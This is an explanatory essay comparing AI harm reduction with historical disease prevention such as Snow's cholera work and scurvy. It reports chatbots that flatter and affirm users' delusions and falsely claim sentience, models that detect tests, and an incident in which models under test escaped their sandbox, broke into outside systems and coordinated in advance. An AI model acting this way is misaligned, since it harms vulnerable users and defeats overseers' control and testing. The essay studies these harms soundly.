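# Can AI Harms Be Reduced Before Their Mechanisms Are Understood?

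## What it means to act before understanding

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained to hold a conversation. They sometimes harm the people who use them, and the companies can rarely say what happens inside a model when it produces a harmful reply. Medicine has often faced a similar problem, and doctors and officials prevented some diseases long before anyone could explain them. The usual example is cholera in John Snow's London. AI developers could likewise change what models do and count the harm that remains. Or they could focus on finding out how the models work, on the view that a safeguard nobody understands may fail when it matters most. The large developers do some of both, and the debate is about how much effort to put into each.

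One such harm is the reinforcement of delusions. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT heavily while working on his master's thesis. He then started using it for personal matters, at first for advice on self-development. Within eight weeks he had a severe manic episode. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025, and ChatGPT's replies kept confirming these beliefs. He contacted several politicians, then entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after his discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

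A single case cannot show that the chatbot caused the illness. Mania often starts at about that age anyway, and a man who is becoming manic may well spend more time typing to a chatbot. Such cases also seem to be uncommon. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of those at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. The chatbots' side of these conversations is much better documented. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. It found signs of sycophancy (flattery, or agreement at the expense of accuracy) in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Because the study sought out people who had come to harm, many of them through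 a support group, its figures describe bad cases but don't measure how common they are.

### Effect, cause and mechanism

For a company that wants its chatbot to stop feeding delusions, "understanding" the problem can mean three different things. *Knowledge of effect* is knowing that a particular change reduces the harm. *Knowledge of cause* is knowing which aspect of the model's training or use causes the harm. *Knowledge of mechanism* is knowing the computation inside the model that turns the user's words into a reply.

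Measuring a remedy's effects can help reduce harm even when no one knows how the remedy works. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested several remedies for chatbots' agreement with delusions on four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). A language model played 30 fictional users, based on 40 published cases, in 16-turn conversations with a chatbot. Each user's distress rose until it included talk of self-harm or of harming others. Having the chatbot assess whether the user was delusional, and then draft advice on how to respond, reduced its agreement with delusions. The more obvious remedy, having it assess the user's distress before replying, did not. Both ideas sounded sensible, and finding out which worked required a test but no knowledge of what went on inside the models. The successful remedy was still unreliable, since one of the four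 models, OLMo-3-7B, missed 80% of the delusional messages it was supposed to flag. The experiment also scored replies to simulated users, so it did not measure whether a real person would have stayed well.

We can even know that something reduced a harm without knowing what it was. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 harmed users, gave them to models up to each of the user's messages, and had another language model score the next reply. The scorer agreed with human raters about 78% of the time. The rate of delusion-linked replies rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% for GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4. OpenAI changed many things between these models, and outsiders cannot tell which changes mattered, so a rival that wanted the same improvement would not know what to copy.

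Knowing the cause fills at least part of that gap. Aquilina and colleagues tested two versions of every fictional user, equally distressed but only one with a delusional belief, so that they could attribute any difference in the results to the delusion. In the most dangerous phase of the conversation, OLMo-3-7B directed the user towards help in 37.2% of its turns without the delusion and 8.3% with it. Yet when asked to rate the user's distress, the models rated it about equally high in both versions. So the failure did not come from missing the distress, which may be why asking the models to look for it helped so little.

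*DelusionEval* adds a second cause, the length of the conversation. When the researchers included 350 more of the messages preceding an excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company can therefore limit the length of conversations, or check long ones more strictly, without knowing why length matters. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) offers something closer to an explanation, in which user and chatbot amplify each other's false beliefs, with the chatbot both reinforcing and mirroring what the user believes. This describes how the conversation develops, but it doesn't identify what the network does internally to produce that pattern.

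Nobody fully understands the mechanism behind this harm. Understanding part of it requires knowing how developers make these models.

### How developers train and correct a model

Developers start with a neural network whose weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are random. In *pretraining*, they run enormous amounts of text through it. At each point the network predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. The trained network can continue almost any text in almost any voice, such as a tax adviser's.

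*Fine-tuning* narrows this down. Developers continue the training on conversations selected to show how a helpful assistant answers. Next, in *reinforcement learning from feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the training adjusts the chatbot's weights towards replies that score well. Some developers also have a model grade replies against written principles. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that part of the trouble with delusions comes from this training, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and other researchers have found that training a model to be warm makes it more willing to endorse errors. They call this kind of explanation plausible for the difference between the safer and less safe models in their own experiment, which seems about right, because they did not vary the training themselves.

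The last corrections are made outside the weights. A company writes standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and adds filters that block some messages or replies. It also monitors what happens after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several such layers, including "sandboxes" meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems.

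A *behavioural measure* is a safeguard that developers choose and judge by what the model does, without reference to its internal computation. Developers can change the examples used in fine-tuning, penalise the endorsement of delusions in the feedback, or make a filter stricter. Such a measure is also a *population-level measure* when a company applies it to all or many conversations and judges it by the change in the overall rate of harm. *Interpretability*, the study of a model's weights and internal activity to explain or predict its behaviour, can be used at the same stages. A monitor can read the model's internal state as well as its words, and developers can alter that state directly. They can also examine it after a round of training to check whether the training made the changes they intended.

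### Looking inside

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to reverse-engineer the computations a model performs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that researchers understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

Their review mentions a small example that illustrates these terms. Researchers trained a small network to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2 because the count starts again after 12. (The real network used a much bigger clock.) A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which the researchers worked out only afterwards. Roughly, it treats each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by turning through one angle and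 then the other. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes along the way for a particular sum. They differ for every input, while the weights stay fixed. A *feature* is what a pattern of activations represents, here a number's position on the circle. The *circuit* is the set of connected parts that combines the two positions and produces the answer. Researchers can test this account by disabling those parts, which should ruin the network's arithmetic if the account is right.

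Nobody has a complete explanation of how a chatbot works, although researchers can read every number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain this gap with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation of the algorithm. Researchers know a neural network's implementation perfectly, since it consists of multiplications they can repeat to any precision. They don't know the algorithm, because training produced it, not an engineer, and its parts are not labelled. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so examining each neuron in turn does not produce a list of the network's concepts.

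In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) treat a system as opaque to someone who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for that person's purpose. By this definition, opacity is a serious problem for a team that wants to predict what a model will do in an untried situation, but hardly a problem for one that only wants to know whether a new instruction cuts the rate of delusional replies. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. They argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this mistake, and that no one can test every possible input. Researchers who studied the network's interior found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which explained the mistake and made others like it predictable.

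With delusions, the nearest thing to an internal account comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, among them ghosts and bards, and recorded the average activations for each. Subtracting the average over the characters from the average for the model's ordinary assistant manner gave them a direction in the space of activations, a kind of dial for how assistant-like the model is at a given moment. In one test a simulated user became convinced that he was uncovering the sentience of the model Qwen 3 32B. The reading on the dial fell as the conversation went on, and when he mentioned that his family was worried, Qwen replied: "You're not losing touch with reality." The researchers then replayed his messages while holding the reading above a floor. Where *h* is the activations at one layer of the network, *v*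 the direction and *τ* the floor, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

which leaves the activations alone when the reading ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is above *τ* and otherwise adds just enough of *v* to bring it back up. With the floor in place Qwen hedged, and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. On a separate set of prompts, written to make models adopt harmful characters, the method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability.

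This work explains less than the account of the clock arithmetic does. Lu and colleagues found a quantity inside the model that tracks the harm and changes it when adjusted, but they have not traced the steps by which a worried user's message lowers that quantity. They also chose its minimum value, and the layers at which to enforce it, by trying many settings and keeping the best trade-off, much as a drug company settles on a dose. An intervention on a model's internals can therefore rely largely on knowledge of its effects, as a filter does. The models tested were much less capable than the leading ones, and the users were simulated.

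### Harms that permit trial and error

How much a developer loses by not knowing the mechanism depends on the harm. Replies that feed a delusion are frequent in the affected conversations, and anyone with the transcript can see them. If such a reply turns up in 15 of every 100 test conversations, the developer can tell whether a new instruction has halved the rate by testing each version of the chatbot in a few hundred conversations. If the instruction makes things worse, the developer can withdraw it the same day, but the effects on a user can't always be reversed. One of the 19 users whose logs Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

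Other harms give researchers far fewer cases to count. When a failure occurs once in a million conversations, 10,000 tests without a failure prove little, because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Testing may also miss a failure because the model behaves differently when tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Some failures would also leave no chance to try again.

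An incident in July 2026 had some of these traits. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models that the company was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had instructed them to target it. In August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had communicated and collaborated before the attack, which was not public when the attack first made the news. A company cannot sensibly allow repeated break-ins in order to measure how well a new safeguard prevents them. It can measure this in simulations instead, provided that models behave there as they would in a real situation.

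Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Developers and funders face a version of this dilemma when they divide researchers between changing models' behaviour and explaining it, and these researchers disagree sharply about the split. Much of the disagreement is about two factual questions. The first is whether measures that reduce countable harms also work against harms that are hidden or hard to count. The second is whether examining a model's internals reveals anything that observing its behaviour would miss.

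## Diseases prevented before they were explained

John Snow traced cholera to drinking water in London, and Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in Vienna wash their hands before examining women in labour, both before anyone had established that germs cause disease. In *Turtles all the way down*, Buis and van Roosmalen (2021) use these examples to argue that disease can often be prevented without knowing the mechanism. But Snow and Semmelweis both had theories about what was killing people, and those theories shaped what they looked for and what they tried.

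### Cholera

Cholera drains water from the body through the gut and can kill within hours. Most doctors in the 1840s blamed miasma, the foul air given off by rotting matter. In *On the mode of communication of cholera* (1855), Snow, a London physician, reasoned that the illness started in the gut, so patients must have swallowed its cause. It also passed from person to person, so the cause must multiply inside the body. He argued that anything that reproduces must have some structure, "most likely that of a cell". He thought the cause left the body in the patient's discharges and reached other people on unwashed hands or in water contaminated by sewage. He had published the theory in 1849, five years before the studies that made him famous.

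Snow was able to test his theory in south London. The Lambeth Company had moved its intake up the Thames, above London's sewers, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew its water at Battersea. The two had once competed for customers, so their pipes ran down the same streets and next-door neighbours often drank different water. When cholera returned in July 1854, Snow went from house to house asking which company supplied the people who had died. Many tenants didn't know, so he took water samples home and added silver nitrate, which showed that the Southwark and Vauxhall water contained about forty times as much salt as the Lambeth water. Snow assumed that all this salt came from sewage. The company's engineer later told him that in dry weather the tide carried sea water up to Battersea, but Snow could still use the test to tell the two supplies apart.

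In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow attributed 1,263 deaths to the 40,046 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall and 98 to the 26,107 supplied by Lambeth, or 315 and 37 deaths per 10,000 houses. The comparison is imperfect because Snow had no count of each company's houses in just the streets that both supplied. His totals therefore include districts that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, and those districts may have differed in other ways.

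The previous epidemic, in 1849, provides a baseline because both companies were then selling dirty water. Between the two epidemics, deaths rose from 2,261 to 2,458 in the districts supplied only by Southwark and Vauxhall, and fell from 3,905 to 2,547 in the districts supplied by both companies. Comparing these changes cancels out any differences between the districts that stayed the same. *A Modern Statistical Re-Analysis of John Snow's 1854 South London 'Grand Experiment'* (Coleman, 2020) repeated the analysis with modern methods and found strong support for Snow. *Re-Evaluating John Snow's 1856 South London Study* (Coleman, 2023) argues that a published challenge to the figures fails because the challengers altered the original data and used an inappropriate test.

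Snow also had a report from York, where in 1849 the people of some narrow streets drank from the river near a sewer outlet. Between twenty and thirty of them died of cholera. The deaths almost stopped after the residents got clean water from the waterworks. When this free supply ended, they went back to the river, and eight more died in the first days of September. The cholera did not return after the free supply resumed.

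The Broad Street pump episode is weaker evidence that the remedy worked. Cholera broke out around Broad Street, in Soho, on the night of 31 August 1854 and killed about 600 people. Snow found that nearly all the early victims had lived close to the pump, and on 7 September he put his case to the parish authorities, who had the handle removed the next day. Buis and van Roosmalen credit the removal with restricting the epidemic, but Snow's table shows that the epidemic was already nearly over. Of the people who died, 143 had fallen ill on 1 September, 46 on 4 September and only 12 on 8 September, the day the handle came off. Most residents of the worst-hit streets had fled by then, and Snow admitted that nobody could tell whether the well was still infectious.

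Snow's evidence that the pump had caused the outbreak was much better. A workhouse with its own well, surrounded on three sides by stricken houses, lost only 5 of its 535 inmates. A widow in Hampstead, who preferred Broad Street water and had a bottle brought to her by cart, died of cholera in a place with no other cases.

*Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street* (Brody and Rip, 2000) shows that Snow went straight to the water supply because of his theory and first exhibited his map three months later, as an illustration, contrary to the legend that he made his discovery by mapping the deaths. Investigators for the national Board of Health had a more detailed map but blamed bad air. The parish's committee blamed the pump but did not endorse Snow's whole account of the disease. One of its members, the clergyman Henry Whitehead, later found the probable source, a sick baby at 40 Broad Street.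 Her mother had emptied water from the baby's nappies into a leaking drain beside the well. The baby's father fell ill on the day the pump handle came off, so removing it may have prevented a second outbreak.

Belief in miasma also caused harm. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes how, in the 1840s and 1850s, officials trying to get rid of bad smells banned cesspits in towns and sent refuse straight into the rivers. *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* recounts that the same belief was one reason people overlooked the Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini, who saw the cholera bacterium in 1854. Robert Koch identified it again thirty years later, but even then nobody knew how it made the gut lose so much water. *Dr Sambhu Nath De* (Nair and Takeda, 2011) dates the discovery of the toxin responsible to 1959, 105 years after Snow's survey.

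### Childbed fever

The Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, which admitted women on alternate days. From 1840, medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. Over the next six years, childbed fever killed 1,989 of 20,042 women in the first clinic, about 10%, and 691 of 17,791 in the second, about 4%. *Causality in epidemiology* (Vineis, 2003) gives these figures and adds that the clinics' death rates had been similar in earlier years. The change was that students in the first clinic now also took part in autopsies.

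Semmelweis, who worked in the first clinic, suspected that the students' hands carried some kind of particle from the corpses to the women. He became more confident when a colleague cut his finger at an autopsy and died of what looked like the same disease, although Vineis warns that fact and legend are hard to separate here. In 1847 Semmelweis made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution, which he chose because it removed the smell of the corpses. Deaths fell to 3% or less in both clinics. Later that year, doctors examined twelve women straight after a patient with a discharging cancer, and eleven of the twelve died. The doctors had already washed off anything from the autopsy room, so Semmelweis widened his theory to decaying matter of any kind and had them disinfect their hands between patients too.

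Many obstetricians still rejected Semmelweis's conclusions. Buis and van Roosmalen repeat the story that a medical elite could not accept his findings and that he lost his job because of them. Vineis thinks the romantic story of a genius among fools was largely invented by the novelist Céline, whose thesis on Semmelweis is the source that Buis and van Roosmalen cite. Semmelweis faced more ordinary obstacles. He published no full account until 1861, insisted that decaying matter explained every case when most doctors thought the fever had many causes, and could not show anyone the particles. The lack of a known mechanism probably led to more deaths, because it made a good result easier to dismiss. Louis Pasteur identified streptococcus bacteria in women with the disease in 1879, when Joseph Lister's antiseptic methods were already spreading.

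### Smoking and lung cancer

Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so researchers could not test a suspected cause by removing it and seeing whether cases fell within a week. In 1950 the British epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung-cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 other patients of the same sex and similar age. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 without it. Almost all the men in both groups smoked, but heavy smoking was more common among the cancer patients.

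Patients might have misremembered how much they smoked, especially if they were looking for a reason for their illness. So in 1951 Doll and Hill asked Britain's doctors about their smoking, received about 40,000 usable replies, and then recorded the causes of death among those who replied. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among male non-smokers and 1.66 per 1,000 among the heaviest smokers, more than twenty times as high.

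The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. This would be *confounding*, a misleading association produced by a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that such a trait could account for the whole difference in cancer rates only if it were more common among smokers than nonsmokers by at least the same ratio as the cancer was. It would also have to explain why the risk fell in people who quit smoking. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* (Kundi, 2006) traces Hill's 1965 lecture on judging causes to the dispute over the doctors' study. Hill accepted that scientific evidence is always incomplete, but denied that this gives anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

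Laboratory experiments had provided some support by then. *Peto's paradox revisited* (Balmain, 2022) describes experiments from the 1940s in which researchers put coal tar on the skin of mice and then repeatedly applied an irritant oil. The mice developed tumours, provided the tar came first. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues painted mice with tar from cigarette smoke, and 44% of them got skin cancer. This made the link more plausible, but mouse skin is a poor substitute for the human lung. Doll and Hill had admitted in 1950 that they did not know what in the smoke might be responsible. The only carcinogen chemists had found in it was arsenic.

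Governments moved slowly even with this much evidence. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, three years after a report by the Royal College of Physicians, and American packets carried a warning from 1966. The molecular evidence came thirty years later, in 1996, when researchers showed that a chemical from smoke damages a gene called p53, which normally helps to prevent cancer, at the points where lung tumours often have mutations.

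Scientists still debate how carcinogens work. Balmain discusses mouse experiments with about 20 known or suspected carcinogens, only three of which clearly acted by causing mutations. The others may have stimulated the growth of cells that already had mutations. Balmain's article looks back at a 1984 paper by the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who argued that most knowledge of what causes cancer had come from "black box" studies, which compare groups of people without reference to the biology.

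### Pellagra

Pellagra causes a rash, diarrhoea and dementia, and in the early twentieth century it killed thousands of people a year in the American South. Many experts believed it was infectious. In 1914 the US Public Health Service put Joseph Goldberger in charge of the problem. He noticed that inmates of asylums and orphanages developed the disease while the staff did not. A germ should have infected at least some of the nurses. The staff ate better than the inmates, who lived largely on maize, syrup and fatty pork.

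Goldberger arranged for two orphanages in Mississippi to serve more milk, eggs, meat and beans. Of 172 children who had pellagra in 1914 and stayed under observation, only one had it again the following year. In a Georgia asylum, he kept a comparison group on the old diet. Nearly half of that group relapsed, while none of the patients on the new diet did. When the money for the extra food ran out, one orphanage went back to its old menu and the disease returned.

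Goldberger then tried to produce pellagra on purpose. In 1915, eleven prisoners in Mississippi agreed to live on a poor, maize-based diet for about six months in exchange for pardons, and six of them developed the rash. To rule out infection, he, his wife and several colleagues swallowed or injected themselves with blood, flakes of skin and excrement from patients. None of them got pellagra.

Goldberger first suspected that people with pellagra lacked a component of protein, and later that they lacked an unknown vitamin. He also found that brewer's yeast, which was cheap, prevented the disease. He died in 1929, and in 1937 the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem used niacin to cure an equivalent disease in dogs. This didn't explain why milk, which contains little niacin, prevents pellagra. In 1945 researchers found that the body can make niacin from tryptophan, a component of the protein in milk,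 so Goldberger's first guess had been partly right.

Identifying niacin also made pellagra easier to prevent. Goldberger had shown by 1915 that a diet with more foods such as milk and meat prevented the disease, but poor families could not afford them, and deaths in the South were still high in the late 1920s. Once manufacturers knew which substance was missing, they could add it cheaply to flour and bread, which they began to do around 1940.

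### Infant sleeping position

Sudden infant death syndrome, or SIDS, is the unexpected death of a baby that remains unexplained even after an autopsy. In 1944 Harold Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time did not sleep that way. A campaign against face-down sleeping followed, but it did not last. A paediatrician tested the suffocation theory by covering babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet, and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. The paediatrician rejected the theory, partly because it made parents feel guilty.

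Baby-care books then began to recommend front sleeping. In 1955, Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* advised putting babies to sleep on their backs, but in 1956 it advised putting them on their fronts. Spock argued that a baby on its back could choke on vomit and might end up with a flattened head. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) examined 83 books and pamphlets and found recommendations of front sleeping from 1943 to 1988, based on untested theory.

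They also pooled the studies that compared babies who had died with healthy babies from the same communities. The first two, published by 1970, gave a combined odds ratio of 2.93, so the odds of death were about three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 7.47. One of the studies had also compared the position in which dead babies were found with the position in which living babies usually slept, and some of the dead babies may have rolled over. A careful doctor in 1970 could reasonably have considered the question open. The results were still a good reason to stop recommending front sleeping, because its supposed benefits had no comparable evidence behind them. But nobody combined the two studies at the time, and no more appeared until 1986.

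Britain began its "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991. SIDS deaths fell by 50–70% there and in many other countries as parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Other things could have contributed to the fall, but it was fast and happened in one country after another. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the old advice to put babies on their fronts had caused about 11,000 deaths in England and Wales since 1974. They call the estimate crude because it assumes that without this advice the death rate would always have been as low as it was just after the campaign.

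Front sleeping looked less dangerous while doctors were recommending it. The pooled odds ratio was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in studies from after. Gilbert and colleagues think families whose babies were already at low risk were the most likely to follow the current advice. In the 1970s, this would have made front sleeping look safer than it was, and in the 1990s, when these families had given it up, it would have made it look worse. If the danger had been smaller, this effect could have hidden it completely.

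The mechanism is still only partly known. Front sleeping probably makes babies harder to wake and weakens their control of breathing and circulation. Spock seems to have been wrong that back sleeping makes choking more likely, but he was right that it can flatten the skull. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that flattened skulls became more common there as back sleeping spread. Despite the advice, about one-fifth of American mothers put young babies to sleep in other positions, according to *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

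### What the successes had in common

The popular claim is right that in all five cases somebody found an effective remedy decades before anyone had a full explanation, but it is wrong if it means that nobody had any idea of the mechanism. Snow investigated the water because he thought patients had swallowed something. Semmelweis used chlorine because he thought it would destroy something on the doctors' hands. Without such ideas, they would have had to choose among hundreds of differences between the sick and the healthy.

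But rough ideas like these are often wrong. Snow believed that plague and yellow fever spread in the same way as cholera, but fleas carry plague and mosquitoes carry yellow fever. The argument that babies sleeping on their backs would choke probably sounded as sensible to parents in 1956 as Snow's theory had to anyone in 1849. Investigators could tell the good guesses from the bad ones only by comparing what happened to people who were treated differently. Philosophers still dispute how far such comparisons can establish a cause on their own.

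Conditions in these cases were also unusually favourable. The outcome was easy to count, and there was a comparison group, such as neighbours with different water or women admitted to hospital on a different day. The differences were large enough that moderate errors in the data could not have reversed the result. Cholera death rates differed more than eightfold between the households Snow compared, and lung cancer death rates differed more than twentyfold between heavy smokers and non-smokers among Doll and Hill's doctors. Most of the remedies were cheap and easy to undo if they failed, as with removing a pump handle. Smoking and pellagra were harder to remedy, because smokers were addicted, cigarette companies fought back and poor families could not afford better food. In both cases, many people went on dying long after the evidence was good.

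Studying these diseases also did not change their causes. The water from Battersea was just as dangerous whether or not Snow was counting the deaths, whereas a language model may behave differently when it detects a test. People did react to the research, as when parents followed the advice on sleeping, and this distorted the later figures, but it did not change the risk to a baby lying face down.

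## Medical interventions that failed, with and without a mechanism

Snow and Goldberger found remedies that worked, but doctors with evidence that looked just as good have often been wrong. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* counted 396 "medical reversals", established practices that a later trial found to be no better than the alternative. Not knowing the mechanism explains only some failures of this kind. The British navy lost its remedy for scurvy because nobody knew which ingredient mattered. Doctors prescribed hormones to prevent heart attacks because of a misleading association, and penicillin stopped curing many infections because the bacteria evolved. Doctors went wrong with drugs for irregular heartbeats because they trusted a mechanism they had in mind.

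### Scurvy and the wrong fruit

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body uses to make collagen, the protein that holds its tissues together. After a few months without it, people's gums bleed and old wounds reopen, and eventually they die. Sailors living on biscuit and salt meat were especially vulnerable. According to *Scurvy*, a German-language history of the disease, the military doctor Johann Kramer recommended an effective cure in 1735. He advised ships with scurvy on board to make for Portugal and treat the crew with the juice of the local oranges.

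In 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, tested six remedies on twelve sailors with scurvy. All ate the same diet, and each pair got something extra: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spicy paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, and the other was recovering faster than the men on other remedies. Two men is a very small sample, but no other treatment did nearly as well.

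Lind blamed scurvy on damp air, which he thought blocked perspiration, and not simply on a lack of fruit. To make the juice last at sea, he recommended heating it for hours until it thickened, which destroyed much of the vitamin C. The navy did not issue lemon juice to the whole fleet until the 1790s. Thomas Trotter, who was physician to the fleet in that decade, recalled in *On Scurvy* (1816) that the disease had appeared in every ship on the home station during one severe winter. Once lemon juice became a regular ration, scurvy almost disappeared from the navy.

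Nobody knew what in the juice worked against scurvy. Most doctors credited the acid, though vinegar and sulphuric acid had done little for Lind's sailors. They also treated limes and lemons as much the same. In the 1780s the naval surgeon Gillespie asked for preserved juice "of limes or lemons" in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer*. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British plantations in the West Indies. Lime juice is at least as acid as lemon juice, but it gave only about a quarter of the protection, and processing and storage removed much of that.

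Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages by then. A well-fed sailor carries enough vitamin C to last a month or more, and he could now expect to reach a port with fresh food before it ran out. Sailors drank their lime juice and stayed well, so it seemed to work, but most of them would probably have stayed well without it. Only polar expeditions properly tested the juice, because their crews could go a year or more without fresh fruit or vegetables.

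In 1875 George Nares led two ships towards the North Pole with a good supply of lime juice. About half of his 120 or so men got scurvy, and he came home early. An official inquiry blamed him for sending out sledge parties without the juice, although men who had been taking it on the ships also got scurvy. A generation earlier, HMS *Investigator* had sailed for the Arctic with lemon juice, and scurvy took two years and nine months to appear. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy*, an 1859 notice of a book by the ship's surgeon, attributes the delay to measures such as dry decks, flannel clothing and sea-bathing, but the lemon juice probably deserves more of the credit.

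Mixed results made citrus juice look unreliable. *Addenda to the Report of a Case of Scurvy* describes two men on a polar expedition who took lime juice for scurvy. One soon improved. The other did not, and the report suggests this may have been because he was always worrying about his wife and children. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) called the old belief in lime juice and vegetables "an article of medical faith". By then, some doctors preferred the theory that scurvy came from a poison in badly tinned meat.

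Robert Falcon Scott's doctors went to the Antarctic in 1901 believing that poison in tinned meat caused scurvy. *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* shows that the expedition's planners had paid far more attention to scurvy than to frostbite or hypothermia. The doctors inspected the tins before anyone ate from them, but scurvy broke out anyway. Fresh seal meat, which contains some vitamin C, cured it. Because the seal meat replaced tinned meat, the cure was also consistent with the poison theory.

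In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London fed measured amounts of lemon and lime juice to guinea pigs and monkeys, and showed how much weaker lime juice was against scurvy. They did this without knowing the active ingredient, vitamin C, which chemists did not identify until 1932. The navy could have made a similar comparison on sailors with scurvy in the 1860s. But an organisation that supplies thousands of men changes its bottles, merchants and recipes all the time, and it can't run a trial after every change. If the navy had known the active ingredient, it would have known that the switch from lemon to lime needed testing.

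### Hormone therapy and heart attacks

Heart disease becomes more common in women after the menopause, when their ovaries make much less oestrogen. Doctors already prescribed hormones for hot flushes, and many came to hope that the same pills would protect the heart. American hormone prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*.

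This hope relied heavily on observational studies, in which researchers record what people choose to do and what happens to them. Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues followed 59,337 American nurses for up to 16 years (*Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, 1996). They asked the nurses about their hormone use every two years and recorded 770 heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease. After adjusting for other differences between the women, they found that those who took oestrogen with progestin, a synthetic hormone that protects the lining of the womb, had 0.39 times the risk of those who took no hormones (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.78).

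In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in every other way. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports a trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, of whom 8,506 were given the combined hormones and 8,102 a placebo. The trial was planned to last eight and a half years but was stopped after an average of 5.2, mainly because more women on hormones were getting breast cancer. By then 164 women in the hormone group had had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 122 in the placebo group. That is 37 cases per 10,000 women per year against 30, a rate 29% higher. The hormone group also had more strokes and more blood clots in the lungs, but fewer hip fractures and bowel cancers. Overall death rates were almost identical.

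The evidence that hormones damaged the heart was not very strong. The confidence interval for the 29% increase ran from 2% to 63%. When the investigators adjusted for repeated checks of the data, it ran from a 15% decrease to a 97% increase. But even a 15% decrease would be much smaller than the 61% reduction among the nurses.

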